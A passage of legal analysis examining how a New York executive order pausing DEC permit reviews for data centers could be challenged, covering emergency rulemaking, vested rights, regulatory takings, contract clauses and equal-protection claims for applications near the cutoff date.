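DEC could argue that it is carrying out the governor's instruction and only deciding the order in which its staff handle applications. The act exempts rules on internal management unless they directly and significantly affect the public's rights or the procedures available to the public. A delay of a year or more would probably have that effect.

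The safer route is for state agencies to turn an order into formal regulations, as they did with Governor Andrew Cuomo's 2012 order on executive pay. Those regulations applied to organizations that received state money. In 2018 the Court of Appeals upheld the limits on using state money for executive pay but struck down a further limit that also counted private money.

DEC could reduce the risk by adopting the pause as an emergency rule, which can take effect immediately and last up to 90 days before DEC has to renew it. No such rule appears in the accounts. Even a properly adopted rule could not override the statutory deadlines.

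### Money spent before the pause

A developer who has spent heavily on a project may still have no right to finish it if the law changes. New York protects only "vested rights". Under the Court of Appeals' test in *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), a landowner has such rights only after getting a legally issued permit and, relying on that permit, making substantial changes to the land and spending substantial sums.

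Suppose a developer has paid $20 million for land and $3 million to engineers and lawyers, and has requested a 100 MW grid connection, but has no permit. The developer has no vested right, because it did not spend any of that money in reliance on a permit. The connection request does not help, because NYISO's studies do not authorize construction.

The same reasoning applies to Stream's $142 million land purchase at STAMP. Ashley reported that Plug Power announced the sale just before the order. Buying the land does not give Stream a vested right to build a data center there, and Stream would be closing the deal knowing about the pause.

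A developer who already has every permit does not need the vested-rights argument, because the order does not affect issued permits. The argument matters most for projects that have only some of their permits. For example, a developer with a building permit and a DEC wetland permit might have poured the foundations while still waiting for an air permit. The developer would have a strong claim to continue the work that the existing permits allow, but a weak claim to the air permit, which DEC could always have refused.

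New York courts sometimes make an exception when officials delay an application in bad faith until the law changes. The applicant usually has to show a right to the permit under the old law, which is difficult when the permit is discretionary.

A developer could also claim that the pause takes property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. New York's courts also allow temporary limits on development but expect officials to avoid unreasonable delay. A claim would therefore be weak in the first year. It could grow stronger if the statewide study were repeatedly delayed, because the pause has no fixed end date.

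For many companies, contracts will matter sooner than any of these claims. Kosek and Lee advise owners and contractors to check their clauses on delay, indemnification, liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance for late completion) and force majeure (events beyond a party's control). These clauses could determine whether the owner or the builder pays for a year's delay, even if nobody challenges the order.

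### Different treatment of similar projects

Two developers could have applied for similar 100 MW data centers on the same day in March 2026 and ended up on opposite sides of the cutoff. If one town accepted a draft impact statement in June and the other in August, DEC could have found only the application for the project in the first town complete before July 14.

Pausing incomplete applications while exempting complete ones looks unfair, but it is probably lawful. Under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, courts generally uphold economic regulations that have any rational basis, and cutoff dates usually pass that test. The state has a good reason for this cutoff, because DEC's deadlines were already running on complete applications and pausing those too would have put the order in direct conflict with the statute. The same test would make it hard for a data center developer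 to challenge the order for exempting a factory that uses as much power.

DEC's treatment of individual applications is easier to challenge. In *Matter of Charles A. Field Delivery Service* (1985), the Court of Appeals held that an agency must explain why it reaches different results on essentially the same facts. DEC would have to explain itself if, for example, it accepted one developer's claim that its application was complete by default but rejected a similar claim from another.

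A developer near the cutoff should keep a record of what DEC received and when. If DEC received the last missing document on June 20, had 15 days to respond and sent nothing, the application became complete by default on July 5. The developer could then rely on the statute without having to prove unequal treatment.
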